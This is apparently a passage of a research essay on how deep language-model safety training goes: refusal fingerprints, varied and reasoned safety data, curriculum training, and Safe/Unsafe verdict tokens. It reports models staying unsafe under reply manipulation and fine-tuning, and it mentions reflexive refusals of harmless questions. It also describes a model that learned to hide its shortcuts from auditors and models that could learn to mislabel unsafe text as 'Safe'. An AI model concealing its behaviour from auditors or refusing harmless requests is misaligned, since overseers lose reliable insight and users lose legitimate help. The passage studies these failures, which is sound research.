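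The same thing could happen to a refusal fingerprint. A developer told that its model refuses by reflex might penalize the phrase "I cannot help with that", which is much easier than removing the model's dependence on particular words in the prompt. An auditor who searched for the phrase would then find nothing, but the model could still refuse every harmless question that contains the word "shoot".

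### Training on reasons and varied data

Many researchers hope that better safety data would make alignment deeper. One proposal is to vary the wording of training requests. If "Can you help me" appears in 90% of the refused requests and 10% of the answered ones, the phrase predicts refusal well and the model will probably use it. The model has to find a better predictor if the phrase appears in half of each group. Including reasons in refusals could also help, because a specific explanation ties the refusal to what the user asked for.

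Kim and Kim's results support the view that training a model on reasons deepens its alignment, but only in one sense of "deep". Training on rationales alone made their model better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but did not make it harder to mislead.

Qi and colleagues instead varied where in the answer the refusal comes. They added training examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. This increased the model's divergence from the base model later in the answer and often made the model more robust.

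The order of the examples may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a staged version, measuring how strongly each suppressed unsafe text at every position of 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with the staged version.

That is a large improvement in depth as Qi and colleagues define it. But the 200 answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so the measurement doesn't show whether the models would recognize unfamiliar kinds of harm.

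Broad variety in safety data also seems to help less than variety in the area where the model goes wrong. When Bakman and colleagues added up to 4,000 general safety examples to their training data, four times the number of original examples, the bad privacy advice didn't reliably decrease. Adding good answers to privacy questions reduced it substantially. This fits Xue and colleagues' success with a few closely matched examples. A developer therefore has to know where the model will go wrong before choosing data to prevent it.

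*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against relying on cleaner data. The researchers invented a small medical world in which drugs lead to outcomes, some of them dangerous. Telling a user that drug B leads to heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug for a user who wants to cause heart failure counts as unsafe. The researchers trained a 135-million-parameter model from scratch on different versions of the data and tested how often it gave unsafe answers under pressure.

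Even with every unsafe example removed from its training data, the model gave unsafe answers in 30.6% of cases when the researchers interfered with its replies, and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. It could use the facts it had learned in reverse. In such a case, there is no harmful training text to recover.

Rewriting the unsafe examples to describe the outcome as dangerous worked even less well, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. This is evidence against the simplest version of training on reasons, although the rewrites followed a template and a single warning label is a poor substitute for an explanation. Removing all mention of dangerous outcomes brought both rates close to zero but also lowered accuracy on safe questions to 53.9%.

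In the method that worked best, Li and colleagues inserted a verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every passage of the training text and taught the model to stop writing after an "Unsafe". The rates fell to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%. In a larger experiment with ordinary web text and models of 1.7 billion parameters, the method also made the models more robust than standard safety training did.

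An auditor could easily recover those verdicts from the model's output, and the model's safe behavior depends on them. The model can also stop in the middle of a harmful answer, which is what Qi and colleagues mean by deep alignment, so the argument above would be wrong to class it as very shallow. However, the verdicts may be inaccurate. A small classifier wrote them for the training data, so the model may have learned the classifier's mistakes. Further training could also teach the model to write "Safe" after unsafe text, much as Google's model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts. An auditor of such a model should therefore compare each verdict with the passage before it.
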